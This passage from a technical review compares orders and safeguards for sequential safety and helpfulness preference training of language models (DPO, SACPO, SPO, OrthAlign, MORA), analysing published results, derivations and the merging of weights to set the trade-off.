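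The developers had already given all four models safety training, but the models scored poorly on safety because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The table gives plain averages of Plaut's test scores over the four models and two evaluators, with helpfulness before the slash and safety after it.

| Training | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
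| None | 2.22 / 1.35 | 2.22 / 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 / 1.48 | 2.21 / 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 / 2.39 | 1.69 / 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 / 2.24 | 1.83 / 2.05 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 / 2.13 | 1.70 / 2.12 |
| Both at once | 1.67 / 2.13 | 1.71 / 1.97 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, S→H ends 0.04 points more helpful and 0.11 points safer than H→S. At $\beta = 0.1$, it ends 0.13 points more helpful and 0.07 points less safe. Safety training alone raised safety by 0.8 to 1.0 points, so the safety gap between the two orders is roughly a tenth as large. Plaut gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, but the interval for the average safety result at $\beta = 0.05$ is about 0.1 points wide, as large as the safety gap there.

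Llama 3.1 8B at $\beta = 0.05$ did better on both measures with safety first, scoring 1.20 / 2.39 for S→H and 1.03 / 2.08 for H→S. For the other three models, the two orders differed by at most 0.14 points at either penalty.

### What persistence measures

Plaut's headline result is about persistence, the share of the first step's effect that survives the second:

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S\to H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

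Here $\text{Safety}(H)$ and $\text{Safety}(S)$ are the scores of models trained for one objective alone. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training fully reversed the safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived at both values of $\beta$, ranging from 64% to 105% across models. The same measure for helpfulness under H→S was 11% and 4%, so the later safety step removed almost all of the difference helpfulness training had made.

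The theory would predict these figures, in which safety survives a later step and helpfulness does not, even if the order made no difference and both orders ended at the same model, close to the safety-only one. Suppose all the models lie on a straight line between the helpfulness-only and safety-only models, and both orders end 84% of the way towards the safety-only model. Safety persistence is then 84%, and helpfulness persistence is 16%. The two numbers must add up to 100% whenever both orders end at the same model, and Plaut's averages add up to 95% and 88%. The asymmetry therefore mostly reflects the safety step being stronger, whether it comes first or second.

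The matched SACPO pair shows a similar pattern, with 99% persistence for safety and 12% for helpfulness. The safety step used one-tenth the penalty of the helpfulness step, so a strong safety effect was expected. Safety also dominated in Plaut's experiments, where the penalties were equal. Equal penalties do not give the objectives equal weight, because the scale of each score depends on the preference data.

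A simpler reason may also be that the helpfulness training had little effect. On its own, it left average helpfulness at 2.21, compared with 2.22 for the untrained models, so there was almost no gain for a later safety step to preserve. After safety training, the helpfulness step raised helpfulness by only 0.14 points, while the untrained models were 0.5 to 0.7 points ahead. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was ineffective but does not rule it out, and these averages make the possibility hard to dismiss.

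### Training on both objectives at once

Plaut also trained on both objectives together, ranking each pair by the average of its two scores. Across all training configurations, models that gained safety relative to their starting point lost helpfulness in proportion ($R^2 = 0.77$), and simultaneous training followed the same trade-off.

The trade-off did not come from the data. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across the recorded trajectories ($R^2 = 0.01$). The data also included OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.54 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety over the two evaluators, making it about as safe as the safety-trained models and more helpful than the untrained ones. An agent can score well on both by looking up the missing information before it acts, which typically earns 3 for each.

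The exact optimum of either order would also favour that strategy, because safety training scores it above reckless action and helpfulness training scores it above refusal. With penalties this small, a modest gap in score is enough for even a rare good strategy to win. None of the trained models found it, so real training fell well short of the optimum, and the equivalence of the two orders depends on reaching that optimum.

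The simultaneous runs had their own handicap, a shortage of training data. An average gap of 2 requires one record to be much better overall than the other, which left only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs for the two evaluators. Plaut made three passes over these pairs instead of one, but acknowledges that this does not replace more data.

### Three objectives in a row

Chat experiments with different data are less reassuring about safety training that comes first. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. It compared plain DPO, run in that sequence, with a new method that limits each step to weight changes that interfere little with earlier ones. The table gives the plain DPO results in percent. Harmlessness is the share of harmless responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Helpfulness is a win rate on AlpacaEval, and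 truthfulness is a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Model and source of helpfulness data | Harmlessness (trained first) | Helpfulness (trained second) | Truthfulness (trained third) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, before training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
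| Mistral, before training | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |

For Llama-3, harmlessness ended only 5 to 6 points above where it started. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that training the same starting model for safety alone brought harmlessness to 90.4%, while training it for helpfulness alone lowered it to 30.0%. On Plaut's measure, then, only about 36% of the safety effect remained after the two later steps with HelpSteer2 data, compared with 84% in the tool-use experiments.

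The last objective trained does not necessarily come out strongest. Helpfulness was trained second of three, yet its final win rate for Llama-3 with HelpSteer2 was 72.9%, compared with 68.3% after helpfulness training alone. The third step, truthfulness, probably reinforced helpfulness because the data for both came from the same two datasets. A step seems to weaken earlier training when the two objectives conflict. The table shows only one order, so it cannot separate the effect of training harmlessness first from the possibility that harmlessness is easier to lose.

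The opposite imbalance appears in the two-objective experiments of Huang and colleagues. For each prompt, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers from the starting model. The preferred response was the safe answer that a reward model scored highest, and the rejected one was the lowest-scoring unsafe answer, or the lowest-scoring safe answer if none was unsafe. They then ran DPO on the safety and helpfulness data, either in sequence or mixed together. The table gives helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it, in percent.

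| Answers sampled per prompt | One after the other | Mixed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 39.6 / 99.8 | 54.4 / 99.5 |
| 32 | 34.4 / 97.9 | 53.0 / 99.6 |
| 64 | 46.4 / 97.5 | 54.3 / 99.4 |

The sequential models were almost perfectly harmless but less helpful than the model they started from, which scored 50.0% on helpfulness. Two of the three scored close to the safety-only model's 35.9%. Mixing the data preserved 8 to 19 points more helpfulness at about the same harmlessness. The table does not label the order of the sequential runs. If safety came last, the results fit the idea that the last step overwrites the first. If it came first, they fit Plaut's finding that safety persists. In either case, mixing may have preserved more helpfulness because a mixed run trains on helpfulness pairs until the end.

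Mixing brought no such advantage with ordinary data. Plain DPO on a mixture of SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback pairs scored 56.2% for harmlessness and 71.1% for helpfulness. The sequential run in the table from Lin and colleagues scored 52.7% and 70.9% on the same data sources, even though it had a third step.

Changing the data had a far larger effect than mixing it. Huang and colleagues propose MORA, a method that finds prompts that exercise only one objective and rewrites them to combine both, for example by merging a dangerous request with an ordinary one. They replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such prompts and kept the order of harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. Llama-3 then ended at 99.7% for harmlessness and 76.6% for helpfulness with the UltraFeedback data. In a separate experiment, they trained for helpfulness first and then safety, adding up to 5,000 MORA examples to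 the safety data. Harmlessness stayed above 97%, and the helpfulness win rate rose to as much as 73%. Both orders produced models that scored well on both objectives, but the experiments used different amounts of data, so they are not a matched comparison of the two orders.

### Why later training erodes safety in chat models

Many earlier studies found that safety training is easy to undo. Researchers whom Plaut cites removed it from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 by further training on adversarial examples. Harmless training data also weakened safety in chat models, though less. In agents that search the web, training for helpfulness reduced safety even without adversarial data. Plaut expected the same result on ToolEmu but found the reverse.

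Plaut's explanation is based on a difference in what counts as safe behaviour. In the earlier studies, a safe model refuses harmful requests. On ToolEmu, most requests are legitimate, and a safe model carries them out carefully or asks a question first. Plaut hypothesises that safe and helpful behaviour overlap on ToolEmu, so safety training may already leave the model near a local optimum for helpfulness.

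The scoring makes this plausible. An agent that identifies what is missing and offers clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so it would gain only one point for helpfulness by acting at once. Replacing a total refusal, which scores 0 for helpfulness, with a full answer gains three points. Helpfulness training therefore rewards undoing refusals much more than undoing caution. However, the safety-trained models in Plaut's experiments were 0.5 to 0.7 points less helpful than the untrained ones, so there was still plenty of helpfulness to recover.

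The SACPO results show that a chat model can also keep most of its safety after helpfulness training. The safety-only model had a safety win rate of 0.811. After a helpfulness step with a penalty of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025, its win rate was still between 0.738 and 0.807. One likely reason is the KL penalty for moving away from the safe model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. But the *OrthAlign* baseline also used DPO and lost most of its safety gain, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

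### Explanations for an order effect

Wachi and colleagues suggest that the order might matter in practice because the network may be unable to represent one of the intermediate models well, or because DPO may not reach its optimum. The data and the scale of the labels may also make the order matter.

There is little evidence that the network's capacity is the limit. Plaut repeated all the runs with LoRA components of rank 64 instead of 16, which lets training change the model far more freely. Average safety persistence was 80% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 92% at $\beta = 0.1$, and the trade-off line was almost the same ($R^2 = 0.75$). If the rank-16 component had been too small to represent the intermediate models, the larger one should have changed the results more.

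Optimisation error has better support, because order gaps and anomalies appear where one step failed at its own task. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest order gap in Plaut's study, became less helpful when trained for helpfulness, and its score fell from 2.26 to 1.95 at $\beta = 0.05$. In the SACPO runs, the strongest helpfulness step produced the least helpful S→H model. When the failing step comes first, the second step starts from a model that already has its error. Llama may have failed partly to generalise, since the test used new tasks and a different evaluator.

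Differences in the prompts used for training may explain why safety survived in some experiments and not in others. Plaut used the same 72 training tasks for both steps, and SACPO used the same PKU-SafeRLHF records for both, so the helpfulness step trained on the same kinds of prompts as the safety step. Lin and colleagues took their harmlessness data from SafeRLHF and their helpfulness data from general instruction datasets. DPO compares the model with its reference only on the pairs in the current dataset, so a helpfulness step on ordinary prompts does not directly preserve the model's answers to dangerous ones. If the model learns from ordinary prompts that fuller answers are better, it may give fuller answers to dangerous prompts too. MORA's results fit this explanation, since its prompts involve both objectives at once. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment has varied only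 the overlap between the two steps' prompts.

The scale of the labels alone cannot make the two orders give different results, because it changes the weight on safety equally in both. If both orders produce an overcautious model, raising $\beta_S$ is therefore a better fix than swapping the steps.

### A rule for choosing

If the safety and helpfulness data use different prompts, safety should go last. The prompts usually differ, because companies tend to collect the two kinds of data separately. The *OrthAlign* baseline shows how much safety a later helpfulness step can remove. Putting safety last also makes the safety step easier to tune and yields a helpful-only model for capability tests. It will probably reduce helpfulness somewhat, but the developer can limit the loss with a larger $\beta_S$.

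If the same prompts are rated for both objectives, the order probably matters little, and S→H is worth trying when H→S makes the model too cautious. S→H produced a slightly more helpful model in all three matched comparisons, one from SACPO and two from Plaut, and a slightly safer one in two of them. These differences are too small to rely on without testing on the developer's own model.

That test is practical for models of this size. Each step took about an hour on SACPO's hardware, so training both two-step orders with three seeds each would take about twelve hours. S→H should replace H→S only if its safety scores are at least as good in every seed and its gain in helpfulness exceeds the spread between seeds.

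Developers cannot always choose which objective goes first. A developer who adds helpfulness training to a public model that its makers have already made safe is following S→H, usually with different prompts from the makers'. The developer should repeat the safety tests afterwards and, if the scores have dropped, finish with a safety step.

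## Keeping the first objective during the second step

In theory, the safety step needs no extra safeguard for helpfulness, because its reference model already incorporates the helpfulness reward. In practice, training protects the first objective less well, as the loss of harmlessness in the *OrthAlign* baseline showed. Some researchers therefore add a safeguard to the second step by changing its loss, restricting the directions in which the weights can move, or rewriting the training prompts.

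### An extra term in the loss

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPO*, propose Sequential Preference Optimization, which sets a floor under the first reward while the second step trains for something else. With helpfulness first, the second step solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)\le H_1, \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\ge H_2$$

SACPO does the reverse, maximising helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. With a multiplier $\alpha$ on the floor and the usual penalty $\beta$ on the KL divergence, the optimum is

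$$\pi_{\text{SPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{g(x,y)+\alpha\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives the safety score in terms of the policy:

$$g = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SPO}}}{\pi_r} - \alpha\, r + \text{const}, \qquad r = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \text{const}$$

The second equation is the DPO identity for the helpfulness step. Substituting it into the first and applying the Bradley-Terry model to the safety pairs gives the loss

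$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, m(x) - \alpha\beta\, m_r(x)\big)\big], \qquad m_r(x) = \log\frac{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin from the ordinary safety step, and $m_r$ measures how far helpfulness training shifted the odds towards the safer response. $m_r$ is negative when the two preferences conflict, for instance when helpfulness training favoured a harmful full answer over a refusal. It stays fixed during the safety step, so the developer computes it once for each pair. Lou and colleagues say the first step has already produced the necessary probabilities, but this is true only if both steps use the same pairs. With separate datasets, the developer must run the original reference model over the safety data, and someone who started from a public aligned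 model may not have that reference model.

The extra term changes the weight of each pair in the gradient to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\, m + \alpha\beta\, m_r\big)$$

Training gives more weight to pairs on which the helpfulness and safety preferences agree, and less to pairs on which they conflict. The effect is modest with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the values that Lou and colleagues used. For a conflicting pair with $m_r = -30$, the sigmoid factor starts at 0.43 instead of 0.50. If 99% of annotators prefer the safer response, the margin that fits their preference falls from 46 to 43.

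An adjustment this small is unlikely to change the finished model much, yet the reported differences are large. The scale of the extra term may explain this. The paper defines the term's coefficient as $\alpha\beta$ but elsewhere equates $m_r$ with the reward gap, which omits a factor of $\beta$. If the training code also omitted it, the effective $\alpha$ was 1 instead of 0.1, and the sigmoid factor for the same pair started at 0.05.

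### Counting the first reward twice

The SPO optimum contains the first reward in two places, since $\pi_r$ is already proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting this gives

$$\pi_{\text{SPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r(x,y)+g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The total weight on helpfulness is $1+\alpha$, so for any positive $\alpha$, SPO and SACPO have different targets even with the same penalties. The earlier example with three responses, where $\beta = \lambda = 1$, shows the difference.

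| $\alpha$ | Harmful full answer | Safe useful answer | Refusal | Average safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain second step) | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.680 | 0.151 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.658 | 0.098 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | −0.08 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy misses a safety threshold of 0, which the plain second step met comfortably. Raising the weight on safety from 1 to 1.04 is enough to meet the threshold, with probabilities (0.333, 0.612, 0.055). Plain stepwise training meets it at $\lambda = 0.66$, with (0.333, 0.535, 0.131). At equal safety, the SPO target therefore refuses less than half as often (0.055 versus 0.131).

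A developer can get this benefit without a new loss. Dividing the exponent by $1+\alpha$ shows that the SPO target is exactly the SACPO target for a helpfulness penalty of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$, with the safety penalty still at $\beta$. SPO is therefore equivalent to stronger helpfulness training followed by an unchanged safety step. Its practical advantage is that the developer can adjust $\alpha$ without retraining the helpful model. The weaker effective penalty has the usual drawback of giving errors in the helpfulness score more influence.

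Double counting is a valid result of the derivation, because a floor on helpfulness is a reasonable constraint and $\alpha$ is its multiplier. But Lou and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by hand instead of solving for the value that corresponds to a chosen floor $H_2$, so the finished model may not satisfy the constraint. Double counting also grows with the number of steps. With the same $\alpha$ throughout, four objectives in a row get weights of $1+3\alpha$, $1+2\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ and 1, so the earliest counts most.

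### What the extra term did in experiments

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions, then trained them for two epochs per objective on 26,878 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the main comparison, they made the objectives conflict more. When a pair had one harmless and one harmful response, they replaced the harmless one with a fixed one-sentence refusal and ranked it as less helpful. This changed 19% of the pairs. They trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

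GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which it preferred SPO's answer to the comparison model's, with a tie counting as half a win. HH-helpful and AlpacaEval test helpfulness, while HH-harmless and SafeRLHF test harmlessness. Sequential DPO is the same two-step procedure with $\alpha = 0$.

| Model size | Test set | Sequential DPO | DPO on mixed data | DPO for helpfulness only | DPO for harmlessness only |
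| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | HH-helpful | 81.5 | 87.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| 7B | AlpacaEval | 78.0 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| 7B | HH-harmless | 41.9 | 57.7 | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| 7B | SafeRLHF | 40.5 | 55.4 | 65.8 | 46.3 |
| 13B | HH-helpful | 81.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 | 64.0 |
| 13B | AlpacaEval | 81.5 | 59.0 | 44.1 | 66.3 |
| 13B | HH-harmless | 57.5 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 51.8 |
| 13B | SafeRLHF | 54.3 | 60.0 | 77.6 | 51.0 |

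With the extra term, SPO at 7B easily beat sequential DPO on helpfulness and came close to the helpfulness-only model, but it lost to sequential DPO on harmlessness. At 13B, SPO beat sequential DPO on all four test sets, but its wins on the harmlessness sets do not show that it was safer, because GPT-4's score there averages safety with language quality and how well the model understood the request. Lou and colleagues report that the 13B sequential model always gave extremely simple harmless replies, which lose points on language quality even when they are safe.

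Sequential DPO also seems to have produced a less helpful model than training for harmlessness alone. On HH-helpful at 7B, SPO beat the sequential model 81.5% of the time and the harmlessness-only model 64.6% of the time. This comparison is indirect because it relies on a common opponent. Still, the exact optimum of sequential training could not be less helpful than the harmlessness-only model, because adding the helpfulness reward to the exponent always raises the average helpfulness reward. The safety step therefore seems to have damaged the model, not just outweighed its helpfulness training.

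The fixed refusal sentence is a likely cause, because a network can learn to repeat one sentence quickly. In an overfitting test on 7B models, Lou and colleagues continued the harmlessness step for five epochs and asked 200 safe questions. The model trained with sequential DPO refused many of them, while the model trained with SPO did not. Helpfulness did not collapse at the same second-step penalty in the SACPO sweep, which used the ordinary PKU-SafeRLHF answers.

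The mixed-data baseline was weak because of how it was built. Lou and colleagues merged the two rankings into one by putting harmlessness first, and they ranked pairs of harmless responses at random. This discards the helpfulness ranking where the objectives do not conflict, so SPO's wins in this column are weak evidence that it beats joint training in general.

Lou and colleagues reversed the order on the original data, training a 7B model for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. SPO then beat sequential DPO on the two harmlessness sets, with win rates of 76.9% and 76.2%, and narrowly on the helpfulness sets, with 53.1% and 56.3%. The term protects whichever objective came first, so in H→S training it protects helpfulness at the expense of safety. When Lou and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.7 in the 7B safety step, the average helpfulness reward rose and the harmlessness reward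 fell.

A toy experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model trained with sequential DPO can forget objectives that don't conflict. Lou and colleagues took 10,000 training pairs and defined four artificial preferences, each for a different marker in the text, such as one at the beginning or one at the end. They trained a model on the preferences in turn, for one epoch each. A response can contain all four markers, so the exact optimum of sequential DPO would favour all of them.

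| Method | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

Sequential DPO kept only the last preference. The first marker appeared in 10.7% of its responses, close to the 10% rate at which the researchers had added irrelevant markers to the later training data. That later data mostly lacked the earlier markers, and it seems to have overwritten what the model had learned. The weight on the last objective doesn't explain this, because the reference model should have preserved the other objectives at any weight.

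### Restricting the directions of the second update

OrthAlign, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, leaves the loss alone and limits how the second step can change the weights. It takes the update from the first step, finds the directions in which that update acted, and confines later updates to other directions. By default the first step is for safety, so the method protects safety:

1. The developer trains a LoRA component for safety. In each layer it adds a matrix $\Delta W$ of rank 16 to the original weights.
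2. A singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = U\Sigma V^\top$, splits this change into separate output directions and gives the strength of each. The 16 strongest carry the safety training, and the rest have almost no effect on it.
3. The developer decides how many of the remaining directions to open to the helpfulness step. They are harmless while their strength is near zero, but a helpfulness update will give them strength. OrthAlign therefore simulates the worst by raising the next $k$ directions to the average strength of the first 16, and measures how much of the safety gain survives on a sample of the safety data. A binary search finds the largest $k$ that keeps enough of it.
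4. During the helpfulness step, the method multiplies every gradient by the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$, where $\hat U$ holds the opened directions. The weights can then move only within them.

Lin and colleagues measure the safety gain as the average increase in the log-probability of the safe responses, with decreases counted as zero. In a test on 3,000 examples, this gain fell steadily from 3.72 with the original 16 directions to 2.50 with 28 and 1.83 with 42. By default, they keep at least two thirds of the original gain, which by these figures would allow up to 12 extra directions.

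Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, but it matches their method only loosely. If the gradient of the safety score lies entirely in the protected directions, an update outside them has no first-order effect on safety, and their theorem bounds the second-order effect. The theorem assumes that the safety score never curves downwards, so as written it limits how much safety can rise, whereas the developer needs a limit on how much it can fall. After safety training the score should be near a peak, where it does curve downwards, and the same argument would then bound the fall. The theorem also assumes that the protected directions are those in which the safety score curves most, while the algorithm protects those in which the first update was largest, and the paper does not prove that these are the same.

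The experimental results are stronger. Lin and colleagues added the projection to three methods and trained Llama-3 for harmlessness on SafeRLHF and then for helpfulness on HelpSteer2. The table gives harmlessness before the slash and the helpfulness win rate after it, in percent.

| Method | Without projection | With projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential DPO | 71.2 / 60.2 | 93.8 / 65.7 |
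| SPO | 71.2 / 61.2 | 92.9 / 67.3 |
| Multi-objective DPO | 48.5 / 68.0 | 79.3 / 71.0 |

SPO's extra term added almost nothing here, with or without the projection. The projection raised harmlessness by more than 20 points in every row without reducing helpfulness. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues set the number of directions by hand, and harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26. Helpfulness barely changed with 14 or more directions, so a developer could probably skip the binary search and open a small number of directions.

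In all these results, the objective being protected is safety. The evidence is discouraging for H→S, the order SACPO recommends. When Lin and colleagues trained for helpfulness first, OrthAlign ended at 61.9% for helpfulness, against 62.4% for plain DPO, though its harmlessness was again much higher. The projection may therefore work partly by limiting the second update in general, which keeps the model from deteriorating, and only partly by protecting the first objective.

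### Rewriting the prompts

In MORA, their 2026 method for preference expansion, Huang and colleagues leave both the loss and the weights unrestricted and change the training prompts. They argue that a purely dangerous request offers no way to be both safe and very helpful, so safety training on such requests teaches the model to refuse. When they sampled answers to pure safety prompts, more than 30% received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not improve this. MORA builds prompts on which a good answer can satisfy both objectives:

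1. The developer samples the model's answers to safety prompts and keeps the prompts whose answers average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.
2. A language model merges each of these with a random harmless request and writes four versions of the combined message. The instructions ask for the tone of an ordinary user, for example one who adds the dangerous request as an afterthought, and forbid the familiar tricks of jailbreak prompts.
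3. The model in training answers each version eight times. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a moderation model, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters scores its quality.
4. The developer discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest they keep the version with the widest gap between the best-scored safe answer and the worst-scored unsafe one.
5. Those two answers become the preferred and dispreferred responses of a DPO pair.

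When a prompt mixes a harmless request with a dangerous one, the best response usually answers the first and refuses the second. In a published sample, the user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and also how to make a bomb. The starting model balanced the equation and then went on to the bomb question. After MORA training, the model refused to help with the bomb and explained the chemistry step by step.

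The next table compares the three safeguards with plain sequential DPO. Each run trained for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and each cell gives the three scores in that order, in percent. The column headings show the source of the helpfulness and truthfulness data.

| Method | Llama-3, UltraFeedback | Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
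| Sequential DPO | 52.7 / 70.9 / 67.0 | 51.9 / 72.9 / 66.5 | 27.1 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 39.2 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| SPO | 58.4 / 71.1 / 64.2 | 66.2 / 68.2 / 62.0 | 68.1 / 75.5 / 61.6 | 84.0 / 65.2 / 56.3 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 / 71.6 / 66.6 | 91.3 / 68.8 / 67.7 | 78.0 / 75.5 / 65.3 | 88.1 / 67.1 / 65.3 |
| MORA | 99.7 / 76.6 / 72.5 | 99.9 / 72.5 / 71.0 | 99.2 / 82.0 / 69.4 | 90.0 / 82.1 / 66.0 |

SPO preserved more harmlessness than plain DPO in all four columns but scored 3 to 10 points lower on truthfulness, the last objective. This tradeoff is expected because double counting gives the earlier objectives extra weight. OrthAlign preserved far more harmlessness and kept truthfulness about the same. MORA matched or beat OrthAlign on every score without restricting the later steps.

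Much of MORA's harmlessness probably comes from how it makes pairs rather than from the merged prompts. When the researchers trained sequentially on ordinary prompts, with the same moderation model (Llama-Guard-3-8B) as judge, the resulting models were already almost perfectly harmless but less helpful than the starting model. The merged prompts therefore seem mainly to add helpfulness. Llama-Guard-3-8B also judges the harmlessness test, which gives a model trained on its verdicts an advantage over models trained on human labels.

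The same data helped in joint training, which has no second step. Trained on mixed data, MORA reached 96.5% for harmlessness, about 40 points above plain DPO, and 79.1% for helpfulness, about 8 points above. The H→S results are inconsistent. Helpfulness rose steadily as the researchers added MORA prompts to the ordinary safety data, but in their comparison of the two orders it ended at 64.4%, only 2 points above plain DPO. MORA never pairs a partial answer with a complete refusal, because the dispreferred response is always unsafe. Its training therefore does not directly discourage needless refusals, and none of its tests measures them.

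Lin is an author of both the *OrthAlign* and MORA papers, and their baseline scores in the three-objective comparison are identical. The two papers' results are therefore not fully independent.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Each of the three papers compares its safeguard with sequential DPO at only one setting of the baseline's second-step penalty, so a larger $\beta/\lambda$ might achieve some of the reported gains without a safeguard. Sweeping $\lambda$ needs no new code, so it makes sense to try that first. If one of the resulting models is safe and helpful enough, no safeguard is needed.

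If the model is safe enough but refuses too often, the developer can next try reducing the penalty in the helpfulness step to $\beta/(1+\alpha)$, which has the same target as SPO. SPO makes sense when the developer has the original reference model and wants to test several values of $\alpha$ without retraining the helpful model. Either change weakens the safety step relative to helpfulness, so the developer must then readjust $\lambda$ to meet the safety threshold.

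Changing $\lambda$ cannot repair forgetting. Three signs distinguish it from an ordinary trade-off:

- The two-step model is less helpful than a model trained for safety alone.
- Abilities that have nothing to do with safety get worse.
- Helpfulness collapses even at values of $\lambda$ too small to bring much safety.

In these cases, it makes sense to change the data before changing the loss. Replacing repeated refusal sentences with varied ones takes little work, as does mixing some helpfulness pairs into the safety step. If the damage persists, restricting the second update to a few directions is the least demanding of the published safeguards that produced large gains. It requires the weight change from the first step, which a developer has after training a LoRA component but may lack for a public aligned model.

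MORA requires the most computation. Each training pair requires 32 sampled answers, so the 5,856 pairs took at least 187,000 answers, and two other models judged every one. That much computation is easiest to justify when the deployed model will often receive messages that mix acceptable and dangerous requests, because separate helpfulness and safety datasets contain few examples of how to answer such messages.

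## Setting the balance after training by merging weights

Each value of $\lambda$ in the sweep needs its own training run. Merging produces a whole range of balances from just two trained models by averaging their weights, so the developer can choose the trade-off after training has finished. Wachi and colleagues use merging in a practical variant of their method, which they call P-SACPO:

1. The developer trains the helpful model $\pi_r$ as usual and keeps its weights, $\theta_r$.
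2. The developer runs the safety step once, with a multiplier $\bar\lambda$ deliberately larger than the constraint should require. The resulting weights, $\theta_s$, belong to a safe model that has lost more helpfulness than necessary.
3. A merging tool averages the two sets of weights, one parameter at a time:

$$\theta(q) = (1-q)\,\theta_r + q\,\theta_s = \theta_r + q\,(\theta_s-\theta_r), \qquad 0\le q\le 1$$

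4. The developer tests merged models at several values of $q$ and keeps the most helpful one that meets the safety threshold.

The merging ratio $q$ is the safety-realigned model's share of the merge, so $q=0$ gives the helpful model and $q=1$ the overshot one. The method assumes that $\lambda^*$ lies between 0 and $\bar\lambda$. If the overshot model misses the safety threshold, mixing it with a less safe model is unlikely to produce one that meets the threshold.

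In their experiment, Wachi and colleagues overshot with a second-step penalty of 0.01, which makes $\bar\lambda = 10$, and merged the weights with MergeKit, an open-source tool. A developer who trained the safety step as a LoRA component doesn't need one, because the difference $\theta_s-\theta_r$ is the component itself and merging means multiplying it by $q$.

Merging reduces the amount of training but not testing, because every merged model still has to be evaluated. A noisy evaluation can lead the developer to choose a poor $q$, but it cannot destabilise training, as it could if $\lambda$ were adjusted during the run.

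### What averaging log-probabilities would do

The case for merging is easiest to see if the developer averages the two models' log-probabilities instead of their weights. For each response, take

$$\log \pi_q(y\mid x) = (1-q)\log\pi_r(y\mid x) + q\log\pi_s(y\mid x) - \log N(x)$$

where $\pi_s$ is the overshot model and $N(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the safety step reached its optimum, $\pi_s$ is proportional to $\pi_r\,e^{\bar\lambda g/\beta}$. Substituting this gives

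$$\pi_q \;\propto\; \pi_r^{\,1-q}\,\big(\pi_r\, e^{\bar\lambda g/\beta}\big)^{q} \;=\; \pi_r\; e^{\,q\bar\lambda g/\beta}$$

This is the optimal policy of a safety step with $\lambda = q\bar\lambda$. Averaging log-probabilities with $q = \lambda^*/\bar\lambda$ would therefore solve the constrained problem exactly, without further training.

In the example with three responses, if the developer overshoots with $\bar\lambda = 2$ and then sets $q = 0.5$, the result should be the model for $\lambda = 1$.

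| Model | Harmful full answer | Safe useful answer | Refusal | Average safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful model | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | −1.35 |
| Overshot model, $\bar\lambda = 2$ | 0.009 | 0.796 | 0.195 | 0.97 |
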